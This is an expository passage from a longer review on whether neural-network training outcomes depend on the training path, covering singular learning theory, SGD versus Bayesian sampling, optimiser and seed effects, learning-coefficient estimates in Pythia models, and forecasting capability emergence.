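Suppose two networks share an architecture, train on the same data and reach the same loss, but start from different weights or use different optimisers. According to computational mechanics, both should represent the same belief states, because the best predictions depend on them. According to singular learning theory, both should favour the region of weight space with the lowest free energy. Neither theory's calculations include the starting weights, the optimiser or the order of the examples. In theories of gradient-descent dynamics, any of these can change the outcome, because they affect the path training takes and therefore which solution it reaches.

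The answer partly depends on the level of detail at which networks are compared. Two networks can produce the same outputs using different algorithms, or run the same algorithm in different attention heads.

### When gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling

The free-energy formula describes a posterior, not a training run. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet said that expecting training to go through the same changes as the posterior was "not a theoretically justified step at this point".

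With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) first heads towards a minimum and then bounces around near it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with suitable settings, this bouncing approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) finds that a closer match would require gradient noise that has the right overall size and is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space.

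Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, used singular learning theory to study SGD late in training. They found that, for reasonable settings, if the weights settle into a steady local distribution, that distribution is effectively a tempered posterior, limited to the weights a run can reach. (Tempering raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them.) This supports using the theory near a finished solution, but leaves open which region a run reaches. In the toy model of superposition, no run got from the pentagon to the hexagon.

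### Trained networks and random ones

A more direct test is to compare training with guessing. Suppose someone draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the networks that fit the training set S perfectly. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training set. If two functions both fit the data, and random weights produce one of them a thousand times as often, guessing will also select it a thousand times as often. This is Bayes' rule, with the random initial weights as the prior.

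In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured how often SGD finds each function and compared the results with Bayesian sampling. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and stopped each run once it made no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. That allows about 10³⁰ functions, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The two methods usually agreed on the probability of a common function to within a factor of ten. Average test error was also close, at 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for sampling. The researchers found similar agreement with other architectures, datasets and optimisers, and concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference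 for functions that generalise.

The experiment provides less evidence about internal structure. Mingard and colleagues also found that misclassifying one test image was roughly independent of misclassifying the others, so the agreement may largely mean that the same images are hard for both methods. Guessing weights until they fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so the researchers approximated the Bayesian side with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the hidden features stay random even after the network has fitted the data, so agreement with such a model can't show that SGD and sampling build the same circuits.

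Other researchers have actually drawn random weights, on much smaller problems, to test the volume hypothesis. This holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the Bayesian claim, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian random weights.

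Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while extra width made little difference to randomly sampled networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that randomly sampled networks generalise worse as they get wider and better as they get deeper. By contrast, Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more training data than Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as carefully trained ones.

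In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and used a random walk through weight space to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table compares the test error of the typical network that fits all the training data with that of a network trained by gradient descent, both using their basic architecture.

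| Training images | Digits, sampled | Digits, trained | Clothing, sampled | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. It falls from 30 to 14 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. But both methods also make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a gap. On digits, the sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained networks when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Their two other architectures show the same difference between the datasets. So a larger dataset does more to determine which solution is selected, but it isn't clear that gradient descent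 stops mattering.

### Skalse's complaint

Joar Skalse, in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, doesn't object that gradient descent isn't Bayesian. Skalse, who worked on the comparison with Mingard, thinks that the two are similar enough in practice. The complaint is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Consider a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

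If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, the simplest solution is the constant 1. But the model produces that constant only if five weights multiply to 1, whereas it produces x⁴ whenever θ₁ = 1 and each of the other products contains a zero. Skalse argues that the model will therefore favour x⁴ and generalise badly, even though it satisfies the theory's assumptions.

Skalse's claim that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient needs a small correction. If the data cover many values of x, the volume formula gives λ = 5/2 for both functions. The function x⁴ then has lower free energy only because its multiplicity is 11 instead of 7, which matters through the weaker log log n term. The main point still holds, because the more complicated function keeps its advantage.

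Defenders of the theory replied that the learning coefficient measures complexity relative to a particular model, and that this polynomial is unusual. In a neural network, simpler functions leave more neurons unused, which lowers the coefficient. Skalse agreed that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, but called this an additional assumption that the theory doesn't supply. Murfet distinguished the question of how a model with too many weights can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. In Murfet's view, singular learning theory is close to answering the first question but far from answering the second. Skalse accepted this as a statement of the criticism.

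Some defenders worried more about gradient descent than the critic, Skalse, did. One argued that the difference between SGD and sampling from the posterior is needed to explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition. Skalse replied that memorisation also has some posterior probability, so it should sometimes occur under sampling too. They could settle this by checking whether networks memorise as often as the posterior predicts.

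### Agreement between runs

If the path mattered a lot, repeating a run with a new random seed should often change the result. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the data. Performance, linguistic representations and the phases of training were highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

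*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads that carried out a given step sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Similar components also appeared after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. This fits the susceptibility maps described earlier, which had the same layout in four runs even though individual heads took on different roles.

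These results suggest that the data and architecture determine much about which algorithms a network learns. However, the seeds in PolyPythias changed only the initial weights and the order of the training data. Every run of a given model size used the same optimiser and initialisation method, so the comparison covers a narrow range of training paths.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the broader claim that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's width or depth even without any real agreement. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled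 data, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still tended to place the same items near one another, but not at the same distances. Belief geometry is a stronger claim because it also specifies the distances.

### Forks, clusters and critical periods

To find out when the outcome of a training run becomes fixed, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied networks at different points in training and continued the copies with different data orders. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two finished networks. The loss usually rose sharply along this line if the copies were made at the start of training, but stayed low if they were made late enough. For a small image classifier, 3 percent of the way through training was late enough, and for a larger one it was about 20 percent.

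Early randomness therefore decides which region of weight space a run ends in, but different regions may contain the same structure. In the two-weight network, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss is 1. Large networks have many equivalent solutions, since reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes.

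Sometimes networks in different regions use different strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers that started from pretrained models but were trained with different random seeds. The classifiers formed clusters, with low loss along straight lines between the weights of classifiers in the same cluster and high loss along lines between clusters. On specially designed test sentences, one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while another relied on syntactic shortcuts. The difference barely showed on ordinary test data, because both strategies work there.

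Early data can also have lasting effects. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred images before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never fully recovered, even with further training. Starting with upside-down images did no lasting harm. The researchers attribute the difference to low-level image statistics, which blurring changes but flipping doesn't. Since the networks all finished training on the same data, a theory of these networks has to include the data they were trained on first.

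### Changing the optimiser

Muon, a fast optimiser that developers now use for some large language models, changes the path of training in a way that theory can describe. It adjusts the usual update to a weight matrix so that the step is equally large in every direction the update contains. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version in linear networks. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, simplified Muon learns all modes at the same speed, avoids the saddle points and finishes the weak modes first. In the earlier example, with strengths of 3 and 1, the strong mode takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as the weak one.

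One experiment compared SGD with a simplified version of Muon to test whether the optimizer affects the structure a network builds. The task had seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and every channel had to produce the same four answers. All the signals passed through one shared layer, and the network trained on only 14 of the 49 source-channel pairings. Both optimizers fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also answered correctly on the other 35, and its shared layer used about four directions, one for each number. The simplified Muon network used many more directions and failed on the unseen pairings, because it had memorised the training ones.

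Here the internal structure differed even though the data, architecture and training loss were the same. The result doesn't mean SGD is better in general. In another experiment, each handwritten digit came with a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. SGD relied more on the digit's shape and Muon more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the advantage shifted to Muon, because the pixel was now the stronger feature and SGD learned it first.

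### How long a network remembers its start

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of an image classifier's initial weights, with ten random seeds at each scale. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent for the smallest weights to 58.6 percent for the largest, although every setting reached at least 99.5 percent on the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this spread in test accuracy. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the spread was 4 to 5 points.

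They propose that a network forgets its start at a rate set by the optimiser and its settings, not by the number of epochs. For plain SGD with batch size b and learning rate η_k at step k, their clock is

T = (1/b) Σ η_k²

Over the same number of epochs, training with a batch eight times as large takes an eighth as many steps, and each step counts an eighth as much. The table applies this formula to their results, assuming the learning rate falls the same way in each run.

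| Batch size | Starting learning rate | Clock (relative) | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 1 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 100 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 160 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 4.5 |

Runs with similar clock values have similar spreads, even when their batch sizes differ. The formula also helps explain why longer training had so little effect. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 advances the clock about 17 times as far, while raising the learning rate tenfold advances it 100 times as far.

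With a well-tuned recipe that included momentum, weight decay and a high learning rate, the spread in test accuracy disappeared, and accuracy reached 94.2 percent. Theories that leave out the initial weights may therefore work best for the kind of training that engineers use. But the experiment measured accuracy and varied only the scale of the initial weights, so networks that reach the same accuracy could still differ in their circuits.

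### The same picture, drawn differently

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of networks with the same output but different internal structure. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. Since the inputs cover the whole picture, the researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture, and so see everything the network computes.

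On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from a set of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew the pictures and gradually made those networks larger. One of these networks draws a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Researchers rearranged this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy with SGD to reproduce the picture. The trained copy draws a skull that looks the same as the original.

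The evolved network is symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer, and its hidden neurons form a patchwork with many fine patterns that don't resemble a skull. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

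Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one idea several times in separate places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. Suppose a network has to draw eyes at x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. It could compute |x| and draw a single eye at 0.3, which appears on both sides, or it could draw the two eyes separately. The pictures are identical, but changing 0.3 to 0.4 in the first network moves both eyes, while changing one of the numbers in the second moves only one eye. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still disagree under intervention.

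The researchers checked whether the disorder appeared only because of how they had examined the neurons. Other combinations of neurons looked just as disordered, and so did the effects of moving the weights in random directions. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and with ReLU networks.

They attribute the difference to the order in which features developed. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before a face, and a face before the skull, so each new feature built on what was already there. SGD instead trained a network to match the finished image from the start. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in earlier work the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when it had to match a Picbreeder image as a fixed target.

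The demonstration is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the order of learning, because the two networks also differ in how they grew, how their weights changed and whether people chose among the results. People may well have preferred pictures that changed in interesting ways, which would favour tidy networks. The target was also the evolved network's own output, so a compact way of drawing it was certain to exist. Kumar and colleagues present the paper as a hypothesis to discuss, and say that other uses of SGD might avoid the problem.

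### Can a network be factored and fractured?

The skull result seems to contradict the factored world hypothesis, since Simplex's transformers learned to separate independent factors without any help from the order of the data.

The tasks are very different, though. The transformers were trained on a huge variety of combinations of the same five processes, so a separate code for each process was useful throughout. The skull network was trained on a single picture, with every pixel available, and could fit each side separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn the symmetry, although it might also become more fractured. The 14 pairings in the Muon study show that SGD can find a shared representation when the task has one, at least in a linear network.

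The two groups also measured different things. A probe can find a single direction for a belief even if the network calculates that belief in several places and adds up the results. The network's activations would then look factored even though its circuits were fractured.

To test both, researchers could train identical transformers on the five-process data, giving some all the processes at once and introducing the processes one at a time to the others. All would then train on the same data until they reached the same loss. Besides comparing the directions, the researchers would alter each network's belief about one process in many contexts and check whether its predictions about that process always changed to match, while its predictions about the others stayed the same. If the data fix the structure, the two groups should end up alike. A difference that did not shrink with further training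 would have to come from the path. Forking the runs at different times would show when the difference became permanent.

Testing the Bayesian view would require the networks to be small enough for posterior sampling. Researchers could start a sampler from each group's final weights, run it until the results no longer depended on the starting point, and see which structure it sampled most often. A simpler test would work for the skull. Researchers could use SGD to train one network on a symmetrical blob, then a face, then the skull, and another on the skull alone. If only the first network has symmetry in its early layers, the order of the training images is enough to produce it.

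## Do the theories hold for large language models?

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from small networks, many trained on data generated from rules the researchers wrote. Since late 2025, researchers have tested belief geometry on more natural text and estimated learning coefficients in models with billions of weights. Some of the measurements carry over, but they rarely show that a theory could have predicted what structure would form or when.

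### A hidden variable planted in prose

To check whether a transformer tracks belief states, a researcher needs to know the process that generated its training data. In August 2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* described a way to run this check with ordinary-looking prose, by having a language model write the text while a known hidden variable influences it.

The teacher model, which wrote the documents, was Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. At every token, the researcher pushed the teacher's activations along one of eight unrelated directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The active direction had a 95 percent chance of staying the same at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so each state lasted about 20 tokens. A student transformer with 110 million weights then trained from scratch on 400,000 of these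 documents, without seeing the hidden states.

An ideal observer of this text knows how the state changes and how likely the teacher is to produce each token in each state, and it updates its belief about the state by Bayes' rule. If the observer is certain that the state is 3 and the next token is twice as likely in state 4 as in any other, its belief in state 4 rises to 4.9 percent. If the state could instead jump to any of the other seven with equal probability, the belief would rise to only 1.4 percent. The beliefs of a student that has learned the ring should therefore differ slightly from those of one that can only recognise the eight states.

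Two control students were trained to test this. One learned from text that the teacher wrote without any pushing. The other learned from text written with pushes in the same eight directions, but with jumps to any of the other seven states. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs on the ring documents and how often it picked the current state (12.5 percent by chance).

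| Predictor | R² for beliefs | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76% |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Control with random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Control without the variable | Low | Above chance |

The main student clearly learned to track the variable. But the control with random jumps did nearly as well, so much of the score came from recognising the current state in recent tokens. The evidence that the main student also used the ring is that its R² was 0.08 higher than the control's. That gap disappeared before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the ring helps little.

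### A ring of states

The geometry of the variable differs from the geometry of beliefs about it. Every context gives its own belief about the eight states, while the variable has only eight points, one for the average activation in each state. Belief geometry alone doesn't require those points to form a ring, because the corners of a probability simplex are all equally far apart.

In the main student, the eight averages lay in a ring, in the right order. This could have been a trace of earlier text, since the previous state is always a neighbour, so the researcher recalculated the averages using only text from before the first change. The ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a direct search for a circular pattern still found one that explained 38 percent of the variance. The true order fitted best among the 2,520 possible orders of eight states on a ring,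 whereas it ranked near the middle in both controls.

The effect is modest, because the average over all the orders must be two-sevenths of the variance, or 29 percent. The ring may also have another explanation. Even an observer certain that the current state is 3 must give states 2 and 4 a 2.5 percent chance each of coming next, and state 7 no chance. Beliefs therefore lean towards neighbouring states before any change has happened, and the averages of activations that encode those beliefs would form a ring too. Removing the directions that the belief probe reads would show whether any ring remains. The experiment also didn't intervene on the representation, so it doesn't show that the student uses the ring to predict text.

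There is less direct evidence from pretrained models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* cites work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) in which a pretrained language model read numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model tracked the curve's mean and variance and adapted when they changed. This is a kind of belief updating, but about a process that the researchers put in the prompt. The sparse-autoencoder search described earlier found only one group of features that passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

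Simplex also predicts that if training text mixes many sources, a model's loss should fall as a power law with position in the context, as the model works out which source it is reading. Large language models do show such a fall, but this is only weak support for the theory, because it concerns the models' output and doesn't show how they store their beliefs.

### Learning coefficients and compression

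Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so researchers need some other way to check their estimates. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared them with how far a model can be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. If many directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged, coarse rounding should do little harm. For a model with d weights and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, their argument gives

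bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

The test used checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). The fits left out some checkpoints.

This is encouraging, but it is not a close test of the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, and not for the number of values itself. It also holds only for small tolerances. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ can't exceed d/2, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, while even two values need a whole bit. The LLC estimates also rose steadily with training time, so anything else that rises during training would be correlated with them. Urdshals and colleagues note that the estimates are sensitive to sampler settings and probably differ from the true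 values.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, UCLA, November 2026) compared the geometry of individual components with their causal roles. It used all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B and all 144 of the model's components, which are eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers. The task was to close nested brackets with the right type, as in "( [ ] )".

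Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit by intervention, without using any geometry. Its 26 components encode the tokens, keep track of the open brackets, find which type must close next, map it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. When they removed the directions that encode the open brackets, accuracy fell from 61 to 15 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58 and 63 percent.

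They then moved each component's weights by small random amounts and measured how strongly the model's predictions changed. This gives the curvature of the loss for that component. They compared it with the component's causal effect, meaning the change in predictions after they set its output to zero. Between one checkpoint and the next, changes in the two tended to go together, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. (A partial correlation removes the influence of other quantities, in this case the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.)

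| Changes in a component's curvature compared with changes in | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own causal effect | 0.51 |
| The median causal effect of all components | 0.50 |
| The causal effect of another component chosen at random | 0.26 |

A component's curvature followed the model-wide trend in causal effects almost as closely as it followed its own causal effects. For 82 percent of components, curvature matched their own causal effects better than those of other components, but this component-specific signal is too weak for curvature alone to show which component is taking on a role.

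Ji and colleagues also explain why an LLC estimate can miss a growing circuit. When the loss is a simple parabola in each direction, the estimate is

½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i)

where μ_i is the curvature in direction i, r is the size of the random moves and τ is the weight given to the loss. If τr² is small, each direction contributes in proportion to its curvature. If it is large, every direction with appreciable curvature contributes about one half, so the estimate counts constrained directions, as the theory intends.

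A count doesn't measure a component's strength. Suppose a component's output is sθ, the trained value of θ is 1, and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Removing the component raises the loss by 0.5 when s is 1 and by 4.5 when s is 3, but the learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases. Something similar seems to happen in Pythia-1B. Changes in the count followed changes in causal effect fairly well outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but barely at all within it (0.09), apparently because the circuit's components grew stronger in directions that the loss already constrained.

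At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate with a smaller τr² ranked components similarly to ablation on the artificial strings (correlation 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16). Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and incompletely, reaching about 60 percent accuracy, so this study has no clear transition on which to test the free-energy formula.

### When the sampler wanders too far

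The usual LLC estimator samples weights near a checkpoint, and Ji and colleagues argue that in a model of this size the samples land too far away. If the noise added at each step has variance η, then after s steps the typical displacement of a weight is about √(ηs). At 160 steps and η = 0.000025, this is 0.063, which is larger than the typical weight in Pythia-1B. The median ratio of displacement to weight size was 2.6.

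Their own initial sweep used such settings for single heads and smaller steps for the full model. At the last checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. With the standard software's settings, the weights still moved by about three times their typical size. None of the 48 sampling runs stayed in the region that preserves the model's predictions. Most of the resulting estimates were negative, because gradient steps on the small set of bracket strings pushed the loss below its starting value.

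Strengthening the pull towards the checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because keeping the samples close would require a pull about 7,000 times stronger than in the standard settings, and the loss would then have almost no influence on where the samples go. Ji and colleagues instead made small random moves and accepted only those that preserved the predictions. For the smallest moves in their main comparison, a parabola matched the average loss to within 0.04 percent. Singular learning theory differs from ordinary curvature measures partly in how it treats losses flatter than a parabola, such as w⁴, but at this scale such differences contributed almost nothing to the average.

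The criticism doesn't directly refute the compression results, because Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight, and they measured whole models on a different task. But it means that a stable, plausible LLC curve is not enough. Researchers should also report how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

### Reweighting data for a reward model

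*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) is the largest test of a method based on singular learning theory. It applied susceptibilities, rather than the LLC, to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when a plainer answer is correct.

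Wang and colleagues measured how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the loss on a benchmark. They then calculated new weights for the pairs, aiming to improve performance on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer and reduce it where style pointed to the right one. Retraining on the reweighted data raised accuracy on the first kind of question from 42 to 57 percent and lowered it on the second from 88 to 74 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked for a Llama model with 8 billion.

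This shows that the linear calculation can be useful well beyond small transformers. It is weaker evidence about how structure forms, because the researchers started from an already trained language model and measured benchmark losses, not circuits. Susceptibilities are also closely related to influence functions, an older way of estimating how training examples affect a model, so the calculation could work even if free energy doesn't determine which solution training reaches.

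### Following features through pretraining

Sparse dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, can trace smaller pieces of structure through a long training run. According to Barez and colleagues, studies by Inaba and colleagues (2025) and Ge and colleagues (2026) found that features for particular tokens and surface patterns form before abstract features and features shared between languages.

This order is consistent with accounts based on data statistics. Barez and colleagues also describe work in which language models learned frequent words first, and the loss on particular tokens changed suddenly at similar points in different runs. As with other natural data, though, we can't use this order to separate the effects of frequency from those of simplicity.

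Features seem to form gradually. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits sparse autoencoders to successive checkpoints and describes formation as activations slowly gathering into a small region. A feature's direction kept changing even after its meaning was clear, and settled only late in training.

This drift makes it hard to tell whether two checkpoints contain the same feature. If a feature's direction turns by 60 degrees, its cosine similarity with the old direction is only 0.5, so a method that compares directions might count it as two features, one that vanished and one that appeared. A method that matches features by when they are active could make the opposite error and mistake two features for one. For example, an early detector for the word "is" and a later feature for singular verbs would often be active on the same tokens.

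Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several checkpoints together. They also measure when each feature becomes causally important for a task, which is a useful safeguard because two features with similar activity can have different effects on the output. They found features that emerged, persisted or disappeared during pretraining.

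A dictionary can also describe the weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. In a one-billion-weight Pythia model, one sparse dictionary shared by 32 checkpoints explained 86 percent of the variance in this matrix, while a single set of 256 ordinary directions explained only 23 percent. The comparison didn't give the two methods equal resources, but it suggests that no small fixed set of directions can describe all of training. In the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2, however, 512 directions explained nearly all the variance at the earliest checkpoints, so the matrix evidently began with a simpler structure.

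So far, these studies have mostly catalogued features for theorists to explain. A theory would gain more support if it correctly predicted which feature would form next, or how quickly that feature's direction would stabilize.

### Predicting a transition in advance

No one is known to have used any of the five theories to forecast a transition in a large language model. Barez and colleagues state that researchers using the LLC have detected transitions and matched them to known events only after training.

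The best forecasts come from much smaller models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed, and used the appearance of the previous-token head to predict induction, the ability to copy repeated sequences. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before the model could copy, and the order in which it appeared across the 30 runs almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. A threshold on the training loss predicted that order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

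Howe then settled on a final rule, which placed the transition between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. It was correct in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. It also gave no false alarms on models that couldn't develop induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

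Two further tests exposed weaknesses. When Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful by itself, the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the transition, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the transition would come. A more general rule puts the transition at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. It was right in all five new runs, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,300 gives a range of about 1,300 steps, which is not much narrower than the 1,750 steps spanned by the transitions in all 30 original runs.

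The forecasts rely on knowing how an induction circuit works, not on free energy, belief states or a calculated path between saddle points. In released Pythia and OLMo models, the previous-token head also came before induction, but Howe examined these runs after training had finished. All five Pythia models showed the jump at about 2.1 billion tokens, and with one run per model, Howe could not test whether the alarm could predict differences between seeds.

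### A fair forecast test

Researchers should publish their forecast before the transition happens, including the measurement, the threshold that counts as a transition and the range of training steps in which they expect it. They would then score the forecast once on a new run. They would also need several seeds and some runs in which the ability can't develop, because a method that always predicts a transition would never miss one. Developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so a first test could use models with about a billion weights.

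The forecast also has to beat simple alternatives, such as a threshold on the loss or the timing in an earlier run with the same settings. Howe also cites a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) that uses the batch size, context length and frequency of token pairs to predict when induction heads form. The formula predicts the same time for every seed, so a measurement inside the network is useful only if it adds to that prediction.

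Singular learning theory would first need a way to convert numbers of examples into training steps. A theory of data statistics could predict how much later an ability would appear if researchers halved the frequency of the relevant pattern. Both theories should predict the size of the change, since several theories would agree on its direction.

Computational mechanics doesn't predict when structure forms, so a fair test would check its prediction about the structure's shape. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* proposes estimating how a variable such as syntax changes from token to token in a training corpus, then predicting how a model such as OLMo arranges the variable's values. If researchers published the predicted arrangement before examining the model, and compared it with arrangements based on word frequency and similarity of meaning, a close match would support the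 theory with evidence from unaltered text.
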